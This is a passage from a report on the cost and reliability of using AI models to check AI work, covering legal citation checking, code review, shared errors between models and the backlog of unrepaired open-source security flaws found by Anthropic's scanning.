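The same researchers tested how well AI can do this in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). They collected 1,300 short legal passages, most from real appeal briefs, and planted errors in half of those from briefs. An AI agent running GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84 per cent of the errors, but only 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63 per cent, and 76 per cent of its warnings were correct.

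False alarms cost money because someone has to look into them. For every 100 real errors, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 207 warnings and Claude Code about 83. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends six minutes on each warning, checking them costs about $74 per error found with GPT-5 and $39 with Claude Code. In real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

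The results also depend on the type of error. In an earlier round of tests, the GPT-5 agent found every citation to a nonexistent case. In the later round it found 83 per cent of the passages that misdescribed a real case, but only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave out page numbers.

Free databases also lack some cases entirely, and commercial providers charge up to $100 a query. The test included 132 correct citations that the agents couldn't look up in the main free database. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, wrongly flagged two-thirds. People who can afford only free databases and basic models would therefore waste the most time on false alarms. Canada has less of this problem because a nonprofit publishes most court decisions for free.

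### AI review of code

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) put the cost of an AI code review at $2.97, with an average wait of 9.8 minutes. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in its test before the code was accepted, and people found the other half only later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 caught 80 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second, or 72 per cent overall. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, performed 78 per cent as well at 21 per cent of the cost.

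Human review is much more expensive than automated checking. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). For a developer who costs $150,000 a year, that is $15,000 to $22,500 a year.

| Job | Automated check | Errors caught | Check by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief with 20 citations, GPT-5 agent | About $3 | 84% | $50 to confirm that the cases exist, $600 to read the relevant parts |
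| One code change, Claude Opus 5 | $2.97 | 72% | $37.50 |
| One code change, GPT-5.6 Luna | About $0.62 | About 56% | $37.50 |

The $3 figure is a rough estimate. The GPT-5 agent took about 15 steps to check a passage, which typically contained two citations, so 20 citations would take about 150 steps, at an assumed 2 cents per step. The $37.50 figure is based on an assumed half-hour review.

*The End of Code Review* argues that human review of code is no longer worth its cost, but in one test Claude Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. People and the AI together would have caught 82 per cent of the bugs, compared with 72 per cent for the AI alone. Those extra 10 percentage points could easily justify paying $37.50 for human review of a change to a payment system, but perhaps not for a change to an internal report.

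Other results are less encouraging. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI reviewers detected only about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8 per cent. The two tests used different bugs, so a buyer can't assume that either result will hold for its own code. The original *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers tend either to miss serious defects or to give developers too many unhelpful comments.

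### Errors that the checker shares

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. In their model, the cost of verifying a task becomes the lower of two amounts:

min{w × t/S, ξ/K}

The first is the cost of a human expert, given by the same formula as before. The second is the cost of an AI checker, where K is the amount of computing power and ξ is a constant. As computing power grows, the second cost falls and firms can afford to verify more tasks. But if the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the AI that did the work, firms will count work as verified when it still contains errors.

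Suppose the checker in the billing example normally catches 90 per cent of errors. If its misses are independent of the tool's mistakes, 20 of the 200 errors remain. If half of the errors fall in blind spots that both models share, the checker misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others, so 110 remain. A second, equally good check with the same blind spots would still leave 101.

The company can't see this, because it knows only that the checker caught 90 errors. If it trusts the 90 per cent figure, it will conclude that the tool made 100 errors and the checker missed 10.

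Even so, the flawed checker might be better than human review, because it prevents $27,000 of harm for $400. If the company also paid an employee $40,000 to review every answer, the employee would catch 88 of the remaining 110 errors and prevent another $26,400 of harm, which is less than the review costs.

False confidence does more damage when errors are more serious. If each error did $1,000 of harm, the human review would prevent $88,000 of harm and be well worth its cost. A company that believed only 10 errors remained would expect the review to prevent just $8,000 and would skip it.

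A spot check can reveal the problem. Having an employee review 1,000 random answers that the checker passed would cost $2,000. The employee should find five or six errors if 110 remained in total, but probably one or none if only 10 remained.

### How often models make the same mistakes

AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to a summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). If each question had four possible answers and the models picked wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time.

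The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A small law practice would therefore have done better to pay for one good model than to poll 15.

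*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together perfectly.

Using a checker from another developer seems to help, though studies disagree about how much. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checkers improved results more when they checked a different model family's work than when they checked their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's.

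Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one of Anthropic's models. Two separate reviews by the same model found 43 per cent of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 57 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its having a different developer. Using the cheapest outside model worked no better than having the original model check itself. Song also found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews and excluded one set of them, so these results need repeating.

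Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different developer may matter less than a better model. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept a false claim 4.2 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time reduces it to 2.9 per cent.

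Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages over pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models, using the models' internal activity to tell whether each one treated a claim as true. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. With another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

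A thin-margin buyer should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy on the buyer's own work, and use a different developer's model if the price and accuracy are similar. Adding many more checkers would probably help little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI models gave only about as much independent information as two.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Finding an error saves no money until someone corrects it, and correcting it can cost far more than finding it. Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and other models to look for security flaws in open-source software, which is free to use and often maintained by volunteers. This work is connected to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can secure their software.

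By 2 November 2026 the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. Anthropic and these firms had sent 5,087 reports to the people who maintain the software, and Anthropic knew of repairs for 629.

The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic counts 629 repairs because it includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck used the status shown in the ledger (KIberblick, 2026, *Glasswing*). Maintainers had therefore repaired about 4 to 12 per cent of the reported flaws, depending on the count used.

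The gap between findings and repairs is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows 11,813 new findings between early September and early November, but only 15 more flaws marked as fixed. Anthropic's count of repairs rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) cited in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even by that count, there were about 57 new findings for each new repair. Some of the gap may close because repairs take time. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the debate.

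People also have to check the findings before they can repair anything. Anthropic says in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its capacity for human review is a bottleneck. It now offers important open-source projects free scans whose reports no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

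These reports can pass the cost of checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine were still undecided. If each report took two hours at $75 an hour, checking all 34 would have taken $5,100 of his time and confirmed six minor flaws. The AI's ratings don't reliably show which reports are urgent, either. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

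Companies with paid security staff can respond much faster. Anthropic said in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

If each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known repair took ten hours to fix at $75 an hour, the total would be about $3.3 million. Large technology companies could easily afford this, but a volunteer without a sponsor gives up evenings and weekends to do the work unpaid. Companies that use the software can benefit from repairs that others pay for, as hospitals can with tests of a shared scribe. If nobody pays for a repair, attackers could use the flaw to steal customers' data.

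### Tasks that suit cheap checking

Cheap checking works best when the checker can compare an output with something more reliable than another model's opinion. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and give the example of mathematical proofs, which someone can confirm without knowing how the AI found them. Lu and colleagues also found that AI checkers helped most with maths and logic. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that even a model checking its own work can find new errors if it looks up a source or repeats a calculation.

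A program can check the results of many routine business tasks. It can compare a quoted price with the current price list, add up an invoice, confirm that a cited case exists or test whether new code gives the right result. Not all of these checks need an AI model, and the buyer can usually correct the errors itself.

Suppose the billing company's AI checker compares each of the 20,000 answers with customers' accounts and flags 1,000 of them. Having an employee review those at $2 each costs $2,000, and the checker adds $400. The total of $2,400 is 6 per cent of a $40,000 profit, while having an employee review every answer would take all of it. A very small firm might still struggle to pay someone to set up the checker.

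Automated checking saves less when the checker has no reliable source to consult, or when an expert still has to judge the result, as a lawyer does even after a cited court case is confirmed to be real. For example, an AI checker could compare an AI scribe's draft with the recording of a patient's visit and list everything the draft left out. Most of that list would be small talk, and a doctor would still have to decide whether a remark about tiredness belonged in the notes.
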